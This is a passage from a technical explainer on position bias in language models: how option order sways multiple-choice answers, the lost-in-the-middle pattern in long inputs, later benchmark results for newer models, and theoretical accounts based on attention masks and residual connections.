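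Egressy and Stühmer's design changes attention more extensively and so requires training, which took one to four hours on a single processor for each model and benchmark. The trained models, which had one to eight billion parameters, matched or outperformed ordinary models given the options in random order. They need one run per question instead of the 24 needed for a vote over all orderings of four options. Guaranteeing that order doesn't affect the answer requires more precise arithmetic, because rounding can otherwise make the answer depend on order. The options also can't be numbered, since numbers would imply an order.

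A similar layout in *Maya a1* reduced Laya's flip rate to 0.5%, with accuracy almost the same as after training with shuffled options (86.0% compared with 86.3%). *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) describes another approach that needs no training but needs extra computation. All of these designs require access to the model's internals, so users of commercial assistants can't apply them.

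### Choosing a method

For a single question like the family's, a few extra calls cost little. A sensible approach is to use a model that reasons before answering, present each rotation of the four plans in a separate conversation, and take the majority recommendation. In Hanna and Feng's tests, combining reasoning with a vote over the rotations had the highest accuracy in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. A split vote suggests that the model has no clear favourite. Prior correction helps little here because there are no other questions from which to estimate the prior.

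Benchmark researchers can run every rotation and report the average accuracy along with the flip rate and the skew. This average differs from the accuracy of a combined answer, which measures the model together with the combining step, while most users see an answer from only one order. Researchers who need the combined answer but cannot run every rotation can use prior correction followed by the reversal product, which gave the smallest placement range of the methods in the table from Ok and colleagues.

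A fast automated system, such as one that routes customers' messages, may have only milliseconds for each decision. Runoff suits long lists. Cyclic averaging is about as fast for lists of up to six options, but some answers still change when the options are reordered. If the developer can train the model, training it on the task with shuffled options is worth considering first, because it adds no computation to each answer. It is less clear how much removing order effects improves a system's final results. In Huang and colleagues' test of an agent that operates a computer, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed 21 of 316 tasks before switching to Runoff and 27 after, a difference small enough to be chance.

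## What is the lost-in-the-middle pattern, and how was it first shown?

In the lost-in-the-middle pattern, a language model is less accurate when the document containing the answer is in the middle of a long input than when it is at the start or end. Researchers call an advantage for material at the start a primacy effect, and an advantage for material at the end a recency effect. Similarly, people tend to remember the first and last items of a list best.

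Liu and colleagues named the pattern in a July 2023 preprint and published the final version in February 2024. The models they tested are long out of date. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested larger models with the same layout, and scores in English varied by only two or three points. But researchers still use the original test. In *Make Position Uninformative* (2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues ran it on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and found the dip again.

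### One answer among twenty passages

Liu and colleagues began with 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer that annotators had found in a Wikipedia paragraph. A passage of about 100 words from that paragraph served as the answer document. They then used a search system called Contriever to add 9, 19 or 29 distractors, the passages it ranked most relevant among those that contained none of the accepted answers. For the question "who got the first nobel prize in physics", the answer document comes from a list of laureates and names Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, while one distractor mentions the prize that Ramón y Cajal won in 1906, so a model can't dismiss it by topic.

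The prompt told the model to use only the provided search results, then gave the passages and finally the question. A reply counted as correct if it contained any accepted answer. To stop models from scoring by copying out passages, Liu and colleagues ignored everything after the first line break. Ma and colleagues point out that this scoring still rewards long replies. (A reply that names three laureates is correct if one of them is Röntgen.)

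Each model also answered the questions with no documents (the "closed-book" setting) and with only the document containing the answer (the "oracle" setting). The table gives accuracies in percent for 20 passages, with these two baselines on either side.

| Model | No documents | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answer document alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
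| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points between the first position and the tenth, with nearly 19 of those points lost by the fifth. The fifth passage starts only about 600 tokens into a prompt of about 3,000, so the weak region began well before the middle. At the end of the input, accuracy recovered less than half of that drop.

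The other curves look different. LongChat-13B also did far better with the answer document first, but its accuracy barely recovered at the end. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct did slightly better at the end than at the start, and their placement ranges were only 4.2 and 4.5 points. Even these small ranges are unlikely to be due to chance, because the test had so many questions. If 30% of the answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right between any two positions, chance alone would produce a range above 2.9 points only one time in twenty, by the same calculation as for the newer models.

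### Why the baselines matter

The closed-book score is necessary because a model may already know who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly without any passages. It scored 53.8% when given 20 passages with the answer in the tenth, so the passages lowered its accuracy overall. With 30 passages, the version of the model with a 16,000-token window scored below its closed-book result at five of the seven answer positions, and fell as low as 50.5%.

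This comparison isn't quite fair, because the closed-book prompts averaged only 15 tokens, too few to include the instruction to rely on the search results. A model that was given documents, missed the one with the answer and followed that instruction could not give a correct answer that it would have given in the closed-book test. Claude-1.3, MPT-30B-Instruct and LongChat-13B always did better with documents than without.

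The oracle score, a model's accuracy when it is given only the answer document, helps separate the effect of position from the effect of distractors. Claude-1.3 answered 76.1% of the questions correctly from the answer document alone, but at most 60.1% when there were 19 distractors. The distractors therefore lowered its accuracy by 16 points even with the answer document in its best position, and moving the document to its worst position lowered it by only another four. For MPT-30B-Instruct, the two losses were about 26 and 4.5 points. Position had a larger effect than the distractors only for GPT-3.5-Turbo and, narrowly, LongChat-13B.

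Adding passages mostly hurt the middle. These are the accuracies of GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K), in percent:

| Number of passages | Answer document first | Lowest accuracy | Answer document last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| 20 | 75.7 | 54.1 | 63.1 |
| 30 | 73.4 | 50.5 | 63.7 |

Liu and colleagues also report that accuracy averaged over all positions falls as the input grows. Part of that fall probably comes from the averaging. They tested one middle position with 10 passages and five with 30, so the middle positions, where accuracy tends to be lower, count for more in the average for the longer input.

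### Looking up a random key

Answering questions from documents requires both finding the right passage and understanding it. Liu and colleagues designed a second task to test only the finding. The model receives 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, which are strings such as 9f4a92b9-5f69-4725-ba1e-403f08dea695. Each pair consists of a key and a value, and the model must return the value that matches a given key. They used 500 examples of each size, and the largest were about 15,000 tokens long.

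Claude-1.3 found the matching string almost perfectly, regardless of the number of pairs. The other models struggled, especially with 140 or 300 pairs, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct were least accurate when the matching pair was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) fell to 45.6% at its worst position among 300 pairs. So accuracy can dip in the middle even when the task only requires matching strings. Claude-1.3 could find a matching string almost anywhere, but it was still a few points less accurate when the relevant document was in the middle. A near-perfect lookup score is therefore weak evidence that a model uses all parts of a long document equally well.

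LongChat-13B had an unusual problem when the input contained 140 pairs. When the key was at the start, the model tended to write code for looking up the value instead of giving the value. The scoring counted these replies as wrong, so the low score at that position came partly from the form of the replies.

### Testing other explanations

Liu and colleagues then checked whether their set-up had produced the curve. One worry was that some distractors contained a reasonable answer. For instance, the accepted answer to a question about Robert Griffin III's team was "free agent", but their copy of Wikipedia listed him as playing for the Baltimore Ravens. The results were similar on questions that annotators had judged unambiguous.

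Another possible cause was that the distractors looked so relevant. Replacing them with random Wikipedia passages made the task easier, and matching words with the question would often have been enough to identify the answer document. Accuracy rose, but the models still did worse when that document was in the middle. Shuffling the original distractors lowered accuracy slightly at the start and raised it slightly elsewhere, so a little of the first passage's advantage may come from models treating the passages as ranked by relevance.

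A longer context window didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo use input that already fitted in the shorter one. With 10 or 20 passages, the two versions of the model scored within 0.3 points of each other at every position.

The models had all gone through instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of instructions and good responses. The instruction often comes first in such examples, which could teach a model to give more weight to the start of its input. But MPT-30B had the same kind of curve before this training, with a range of nearly 10 points, compared with around 4 afterwards.

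Model size mattered more. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters did better only with information at the end of the input, while the 13- and 70-billion versions did better with information at either end. Sensitivity to position therefore did not simply decrease as models in this family grew. The 13-billion version's accuracy varied by 20 points across positions before further training and by 10 after it. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers had found only an advantage for the end because their models were too small.

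They also tested encoder-decoder models, which process the whole input in both directions before they write anything. The accuracy of one of these, Flan-UL2, varied by only 1.9 points with the answer's position on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the longest it saw in training. On longer inputs, it also did worse when the answer was in the middle. This fits the idea that reading in one direction contributes to the curve, but Flan-UL2 also differs from the other models in its training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

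Putting the question before the passages as well as after them gives an ordinary model a similar advantage, because it can then use the question while processing each passage. With this change, every model solved the key lookup almost perfectly, and GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K)'s worst score with 300 pairs rose from 45.6% to 100%. Accuracy on the document task hardly changed, rising slightly when the answer document was first and falling slightly elsewhere. Ma and colleagues found that repeating the question deepened the dip in Vicuna-7B. Having the question only at the end seems to explain the lookup failures, but it can't be the main reason for the dip with documents.

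GPT-4 was the strongest model available, but testing it in full would have cost more than $6,000, so it was tested on a sample of 500 questions. It was more accurate than the other models, but it still did worst when the relevant information was in the middle of the input.

### From 20 passages to 50

In ordinary use, a search system may return several passages that contain the answer, or none, rather than exactly one. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a case study in which they gave the models the 5 to 50 passages that Contriever ranked highest. They compared how often the passages included an answer with how often the model's reply did.

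The share of questions whose answer appeared in the retrieved passages kept rising after the models' accuracy had nearly levelled off. Going from 20 to 50 passages added only about 1.5 points to GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy and about one point to Claude-1.3's. Liu and colleagues suggest moving the most relevant passages towards the start or giving the model fewer passages.

The case study is better evidence for sending fewer passages than for a claim about position. Each extra passage lengthened the input and added a possible distractor, so the models might have gained just as little if they had used every position equally well.

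### What the study did not test

The longest document inputs averaged about 4,400 tokens by GPT-3.5-Turbo's count, and the sixty-page lease is about nine times as long. Of the models in the main tests, only the 100,000-token version of Claude-1.3 could have fit the whole lease, and the study has no results for it at that length. The lease is also one continuous text whose clauses refer to each other, whereas the study's passages were independent and one passage was enough to answer the question.

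A model may answer a question about the Nobel Prize correctly from memory even if it overlooks the relevant Wikipedia passage, which would hide some of the effect of position. It has no memory of a private document such as the user's lease, so the effect there could be larger than these scores suggest.

The study predates thinking models, and its prompts didn't ask for written reasoning or for quotations from the passages. It also didn't report how many individual answers changed. However, the accuracies imply that when the answer document moved from first to tenth place, GPT-3.5-Turbo got at least 29% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong.

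The tests with 20 passages also skipped positions two to four, although GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell most between the first position and the fifth. In 2025, *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, by Hutter, Rau and colleagues, reported tests of every position in inputs of five and ten passages. When the distractors looked relevant, Llama 2 7B generally did worse with the answer passage near the end, while Mixtral, a larger model, did worse with it near the start. In one test with five passages, Llama 2 7B did best when the answer passage was in the middle. With random distractors, neither model showed a significant position effect.

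Llama 2 7B usually favoured the beginning in these shorter inputs, but it had favoured the end in the 20-passage test by Liu and colleagues. A curve measured on one set of documents and prompts may therefore not predict even the direction of the effect on another set for the same model.

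## Do current models still miss material in the middle?

Models from 2025 onwards rarely miss a single, clearly stated fact, wherever it appears in a long input. Position still matters in some harder tests, especially when the input contains misleading passages or several similar problems. Many published scores can't show whether models miss material in the middle, because they measure only how accuracy changes as the input gets longer.

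### One fact in a long text

The simplest test, known as needle-in-a-haystack, is to hide one out-of-place statement in a long text and ask the model about it. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, McKinnon (2025), who works for Google, ran a version of this test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has a context window of about a million tokens. McKinnon inserted 20 invented exchanges at even intervals into the scripts of the sitcom *Friends*. In one, Monica tells Phoebe that her favourite ice cream flavour is honey lavender. The model received 26 questions about these exchanges in a single request, with thinking switched off. It answered all 26 correctly at each of seven text lengths, the longest of which filled 92% of the window.

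The perfect score shows no loss from length or position, but the test was small. Across the seven lengths, roughly 60 questions concerned the middle third of the text. A model that missed one in twenty such questions on average would still answer all 60 correctly about 5% of the time, so the result rules out a large drop in accuracy there but not a small one. McKinnon also notes that the test had no paraphrased questions and no competing facts.

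Zahn and Chana (2026) did include competing facts in *Facts as First-Class Objects*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 7,000 statements about drugs, many of them nearly identical. For example, one statement gives the concentration at which erlotinib inhibits a protein called EGFR, and another gives the concentration for the same drug and a different protein. The model found the right number every time, even when the statements filled 97.5% of its 200,000-token window. Zahn and Chana had expected accuracy to fall, and they advocate an alternative to keeping facts in the prompt, so they had little reason to overstate the model's accuracy.

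GPT-4o, an older model, got nothing right on the same test at 3,000 statements, or around 80,000 tokens. Because it failed at every position, the cause was the length of the input rather than position.

Zahn and Chana suggest that their questions were easier than those in the original lost-in-the-middle study because each named a drug, a protein and a type of test, and only one statement matched all three. If the lease has one plainly worded clause about leaving early, these results make it unlikely that a model of this generation missed it just because it was on page thirty-one. A clause that only implies the answer is harder to find.

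Counting right answers can also miss a weakness too small to cause mistakes. Perplexity is a more sensitive measure, and it is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports it for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B before any instruction tuning. With inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the perplexity of the answer was particularly high when the relevant fact was between 30% and 80% of the way through. Further training on long texts reduced this considerably.

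### What an average can hide

A score averaged over positions cannot show a position effect. An average of 70% over six positions could mean 70% at each, or 84% at five and 0% at the sixth. Only an average near 100% limits how low accuracy can be at any one position. If the average over five positions is 95%, for example, accuracy at the worst position can't be below 75%.

For most of the retrieval questions in *HELMET*, a benchmark for long inputs, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) inserted the answer document at six evenly spaced depths among distractors that a search system had ranked as relevant. *HELMET*'s averages give the middle the same weight at every input length, unlike those in the original lost-in-the-middle study.

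When the input grew from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o's average score on the retrieval questions fell from 73.9% to 70.2%. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 74.0% to 56.2%, and Mistral Nemo, a smaller open model, fell from 67.8% to 40.0%. These losses came from the added length and the extra distractors that came with it. The averages don't show whether scores fell equally at every depth or most in the middle.

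Llama-3.1-70B scored perfectly on the needle test at all of these lengths, so finding one odd sentence is weak evidence of how well a model handles distractors that look relevant. Across 35 models, Yen and colleagues found that the needle test had a rank correlation of at most 0.8 with any of their more practical types of task.

Developers' own reports don't supply the missing evidence. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the main results tables for four recent models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1). None of the tables included any of seven well-known families of long-context benchmarks, though all four gave scores for coding and for agents that use a browser or a terminal. GLM-5.1's developer did report needle tests, but on a much smaller model that it used to compare designs. Zhang and colleagues also examined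 11 popular long-context benchmarks, none of which varied the position of a reasoning task, the surrounding text and the input length together.

### Twenty documents again

The closest thing to a repeat of the 2023 experiment on recent models is the document test by Li and colleagues. They placed the answer document at the same five positions among 20 documents, but took the questions from MLQA, a multilingual collection. These are the placement ranges in percentage points, without thinking:

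| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In English, the difference is below three points for six of these eight models, which is about what chance would produce. It was 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. Every input had 20 documents, so none of the differences come from length.

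Results in the other languages are less reassuring. Under the assumptions of the earlier chance calculation, a range above 3.9 points should occur in about one test in 20, but it occurs in 11 of the 24 non-English results, including six of the eight in Arabic. Both DeepSeek models have Arabic ranges above six points. Size alone doesn't explain which models do well, because DeepSeek-V4's range averages 4.1 points over the four languages, the same as that of Qwen3-8B, a model about 200 times smaller.

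The comparison with 2023 also favors the newer models, because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random from the other MLQA documents, while the main 2023 test used relevant-looking ones. With random distractors, Hutter and colleagues found no significant position effect even in older models. Li and colleagues' results therefore show that recent models find a relevant document among unrelated ones almost equally well at any position, at least in English. They didn't test distractors on a similar topic, such as 19 passages about other Nobel Prizes.

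Accuracy also still dipped slightly in the middle. Li and colleagues describe a distinct U shape in most models, with higher accuracy at both ends, which is harder to attribute to chance than any one of the small ranges. In their multiple-choice tests, models favoured only the first position. A model's preference for the first health plan and its neglect of a clause in the middle of a lease may therefore be separate problems.

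Switching on thinking made the curves for DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 more even. To find out why, Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly at more of the five positions with thinking than without. They sorted the errors that thinking had repaired into three types:

| Error without thinking | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compare or reconcile conflicting documents | 38.4% | 25 |
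| Did not cite the most relevant document | 27.7% | 18 |
| No clear reason | 33.9% | 22 |

The largest category is surprising, since randomly chosen documents should rarely conflict about the same question. The selection also limits what we can conclude from the table. The 65 would include a question that the model got wrong at all five positions without thinking and right at all five with thinking, even though position made no difference in either case. The 65 are errors that thinking corrects in general, and it may be that only some of them are related to the middle.

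### How full the window is

The pattern may change as an input approaches the size of a model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They varied the input length from 6% to 100% of each model's window and put the relevant text at the start, in the middle or at the end of irrelevant padding.

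The true-or-false questions came in pairs, with one lookup question and one reasoning question. For example, the text might establish that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. The lookup question asks whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question asks whether Samantha is younger than Julian. Each of the four question sets had 100 pairs.

With $a_F$, $a_M$ and $a_L$ for the accuracy at the first, middle and last positions, they measured the strength of the lost-in-the-middle effect as

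$$\text{LiMi} = (a_F - a_M) + (a_L - a_M)$$

if the middle is worse than both ends, and as zero otherwise. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 95% would give 10 + 15 = 25 points.

The effect was strongest when the input filled up to half the window, peaking at about 25% for reasoning questions and 38% for lookup questions. Beyond half, it declined sharply because accuracy at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, not because the models got better at using the middle. Accuracy at the end held up. In the example above, if accuracy at the start dropped from 90% to 75%, LiMi would fall from 25 to zero, but the placement range would grow from 15 points to 20. When its window was full, Llama-3-70B answered reasoning questions most accurately with the relevant text at the end, less accurately with it in the middle and least accurately with it at the start.

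This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Those that found a dip in the middle mostly used inputs of a few thousand tokens, while one that used about 100,000 found none. If the dip depends on the fraction of the window filled, the 40,000-token lease is at risk in a model with a 128,000-token window, which it fills about a third of. It would fill only 4% of a million-token window, less than the smallest fraction tested.

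But the rule doesn't seem to hold for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no errors with facts at the start of nearly full windows. The lookup questions in Veseli and colleagues' test were barely harder than the ones about Monica's ice cream, so the newer models are probably better at finding such facts, though the two kinds of test also differ in other ways.

Veseli and colleagues also found that most of the position effect in reasoning came from the lookup step. Qwen-2.5-32B answered 82% of the reasoning questions correctly when it got the paired lookup question right, and 38% when it got the lookup wrong. When the lookup was correct, reasoning accuracy varied much less with position, and for some models hardly at all. This doesn't perfectly separate lookup from reasoning, because a model that guesses on a true-or-false question will be right half the time, so some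 of the correct lookups were lucky guesses.

### When the other passages are misleading

Real search results often include passages that seem to answer the question but don't. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) tested how position changes the effect of these misleading passages as well as the useful ones.

They gave a model a question with one passage that lacked the answer, and told it to abstain if it couldn't find the answer. They defined the passage's distracting effect as the probability that the model answered anyway. A distractor is hard if this probability is above 0.8 and weak if it is below 0.2. For more than 60% of the questions, the top ten passages from their better search systems included at least one hard distractor.

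They then put the answer document at each of five positions, with either four weak distractors or three weak ones and a hard one. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, in percent:

| Hard distractor | Answer 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

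When all the distractors were weak, moving the answer document changed the score by up to 3.7 points. A hard distractor lowered the score by about six points on average in the third position and by more than seven in the fifth. A misleading passage had the most influence in the same position where the answer document was most effective, and adding one affected the score more than moving the answer document did.

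Cuconasu and colleagues next used the passages that a search system had really returned and arranged the top five in different ways. In the last two columns, they used the results of the controlled test to put the highest-ranked passages where the model made best use of an answer, or where distractors did least harm. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | As ranked | Reversed | Shuffled | Best places for answers | Safest places for distractors |
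|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

No arrangement differed significantly from shuffling, though with ten passages, one arrangement beat it by about two points for one search system. The proposed explanation for the lack of a significant difference is that useful and highly misleading passages both tend to rank near the top, so moving the top passages to a favoured position gives both kinds more influence.

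This is good evidence that a developer would gain little average accuracy by rearranging search results for these models. It is weaker evidence that position doesn't matter to an individual user, because Cuconasu and colleagues don't report how many answers changed. They also used only five or ten passages, so their result doesn't carry over to long documents.

Accuracy probably held steady across positions partly because the models had memorized some of the answers. Without any passages, Llama 3.3 70B answered 92.2% of the questions in TriviaQA but only 49.6% in PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. In the three smaller models, the position of the answer document mattered more on PopQA, which supports the earlier suspicion that position matters more for private documents like the lease.

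### When the question itself is in the middle

Zhang and colleagues found the largest recent position effects when they moved the task instead of the evidence. They put each school maths problem either at the end of the input or in the middle of other material. In one version, that material was other maths problems with worked solutions, and in another it was the same kind of problems without solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 50 problems per condition. The last column is for inputs with the problem in both places.

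| Model | Solved problems, 64K tokens: end | Middle | Unsolved problems, 8K tokens: end | Middle | Middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96 | 8 | 98 | 22 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 | 100 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90 | 56 | 90 | 64 | 92 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 98 | 98 | 94 | 80 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 | 96 |
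| Kimi K2.5 | 98 | 92 | 94 | 40 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 | 98 |

Length alone did almost no harm here. With the problem at the end and solved problems around it, every model scored between 86% and 100% at all three lengths tested. But the harm from the middle position grew with length in the vulnerable models. MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000.

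Newer models did better among solved problems, and for three of the four newest, accuracy in the middle was within four points of accuracy at the end. Among unsolved problems, all four lost at least 20 points at 8,000 tokens. Three of them had thinking switched on, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose accuracy was nearly the same at every position in Li and colleagues' document test. Thinking therefore doesn't prevent position effects in every task.

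But these models probably didn't miss the material in the middle. In the five older models tested, 76% of the wrong answers when the target was in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end, so the models seem often to have solved the wrong problem. People normally put the question they want answered at the end of a prompt, which gives some reason for a model to answer an unsolved problem there. When the surrounding problems are already solved, the target is the only one without a solution, which may be why the newest models could pick it out. How clearly the prompt marks the target would matter a great deal, and to the extent that the last position signals which problem to solve, this isn't a pure order effect.

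Zhang and colleagues also compared only the middle with the end. Because they didn't test the start, their results could reflect either a dip in the middle or an advantage for whatever comes last. Either way, users risk a worse answer if they put the question before a long document than if they put it after the document or repeat it there.

### Questions that need several facts

Answering many questions about a lease requires more than one clause. One may allow the tenant to leave early, another may set the notice period, and a third may define when that period starts. A model that reliably finds any single clause could still fail to use all three together.

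Zahn and Chana found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was only 31.6% when an answer required combining several of the drug facts in its prompt, compared with 100% when it required a single fact. They don't break this result down by position, so it's unclear how much, if at all, the facts' places in the prompt contributed. The extra reasoning alone could have caused the errors.

Testing position is also more complicated when a task requires several facts, because researchers can vary the distance between them as well as their depth. Veseli and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping all the relevant statements together. Tian and colleagues did vary the distance in a 2025 study, and reached the conclusion given in its title, *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*.

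*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) features two benchmarks of this more demanding kind. In MRCR v2, a long conversation contains several identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. In GraphWalks, the model receives a long list of connections between points and must trace a route outwards from one of them. A low score on either shows that a model struggles with long inputs, but not that it neglects the middle. The order of the requests in MRCR v2 is also part of the task, because nothing else distinguishes them.

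The table sets out the findings by task, with losses from length and from position in separate columns.

| Task | Models | Loss from length | Loss from position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer among 20 relevant-looking passages (Liu and colleagues) | 2023 | Yes, mostly in the middle for GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4 to 22 points in the four main models |
| One plainly stated fact (McKinnon; Zahn and Chana) | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | None found up to 92% and 97.5% of the window | None found |
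| Answers among retrieved passages, 8K to 128K tokens (Yen and colleagues) | 2024 | From 4 points for GPT-4o to 28 for Mistral Nemo | Not visible in the average |
| True-or-false questions in padded text (Veseli and colleagues) | Open models, 2024–25 | Mainly at the start once the window is over half full | Middle worst up to half full, then an advantage for the end |
| One answer among 20 random documents (Li and colleagues) | 2025–26 | Not tested | 2 to 3 points in English for six of eight models, over 6 in Arabic for three |
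| Top 5 or 10 search results (Cuconasu and colleagues) | Open models, 2024 | Not tested | Up to about 5 points in controlled tests, little change in average accuracy with real results |
| A maths problem among unsolved ones, 8K tokens (Zhang and colleagues) | Four newest models, 2026 | None visible with the problem at the end | 20 to 56 points lower in the middle than at the end |
| Several facts combined (Zahn and Chana) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Not separated from difficulty | Not measured |

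## Why is the middle used less, and what helps?

Researchers have two main explanations for why language models use the middle of an input less. The models' architecture may give the start and end more influence even before training, and training may reward models for using those parts. Both can be true of the same model, and either could affect an answer through the model's attention, which researchers can measure and, in open models, change.

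### Influence before training

The attention mask lets each token use information from earlier tokens but not from later ones, so every later token can use information from the first. Each then passes that information on to the tokens after it, so the start of the input gains influence through many paths.

An input of four tokens is enough to show this. Assume that each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, which is roughly what an untrained model does. The model predicts the next word from token 4, so what matters is how much of each token ends up there. After one layer, token 4 is an equal mixture of all four. In the second layer it averages the four tokens again, but most of them are now mixtures. Token 1 is still entirely itself, and it also makes up half of token 2, a third of token 3 and a quarter of token 4. Its share of the new average is

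$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac{25}{48}\approx 52\%.$$

Token 4's share of itself has meanwhile dropped from 25% to 6%.

Models also have residual connections, which add each layer's output to the numbers a token already has instead of replacing them. Suppose each token keeps half of its old content and takes the other half from the average. The table shows what token 4 then consists of, in percent:

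| Set-up | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, mask only | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Two layers, mask only | 52.1 | 27.1 | 14.6 | 6.3 |
| Three layers, mask only | 72.0 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Two layers, half kept | 25.5 | 19.3 | 16.1 | 39.1 |
| Three layers, half kept | 37.9 | 22.0 | 15.6 | 24.4 |

With the mask alone, the start takes over. With residual connections, both ends have more influence than the tokens between them.

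Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, works out these sums for inputs of any length. For a long input and $H$ layers with the mask only, material at a fraction $x$ of the way through has the influence

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1},$$

where 1 would be an even share. With three layers, this gives 10.6 for material 1% of the way through and 0.24 for material at the halfway point.

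To check the theory, Chowdhury calculated how strongly a small change to each of 2,048 input tokens would affect the last one in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. Influence was high at the start, low in the middle and very high at the final token. Removing the positional encoding made almost no difference. Ordinary training deepened this U shape, increasing the ratio between the highest and lowest influence from about 100 to about 1,000.

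The architectural account doesn't fully explain why a *document* near the end does well, because the residual connection preserves only the last token, which in most tests belongs to the question or to the instructions after it. Chowdhury found that training spreads the advantage over the last 10 to 15% of the input, or two to three passages in a prompt with 20. So even on this account, training seems to contribute to the advantage.

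Low influence in this sense doesn't have to mean low accuracy, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that it does. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found single facts anywhere in nearly full context windows. If their architecture is similar to the one Chowdhury analyzes, a thousandfold difference in influence can exist without causing wrong answers on this kind of task.

### Distance and depth

Many positional encodings reduce the attention a token gives to distant tokens, which favours the end. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, studied how this competes with the mask. Suppose each layer multiplies the attention to a token $x$ places back by $e^{-mx}$. After $t$ layers, the total influence of that token is proportional, up to constant factors, to

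$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the routes from the earlier token to the current one, and it grows with distance and with the number of layers. With $t$ layers, the product is largest at a distance of about $t/(e^m-1)$. For $m = 0.1$, that is 95 tokens back with ten layers and 285 with thirty, so the peak is further back towards the start in deeper models.

This curve has a single peak, which can be at the start, at the end or somewhere in between, so it can't dip in the middle. The mask and a distance penalty therefore don't explain the lost-in-the-middle pattern by themselves. The theory leaves out residual connections, and without a distance penalty it predicts that a deep enough model would use only the first token, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge real models don't do.

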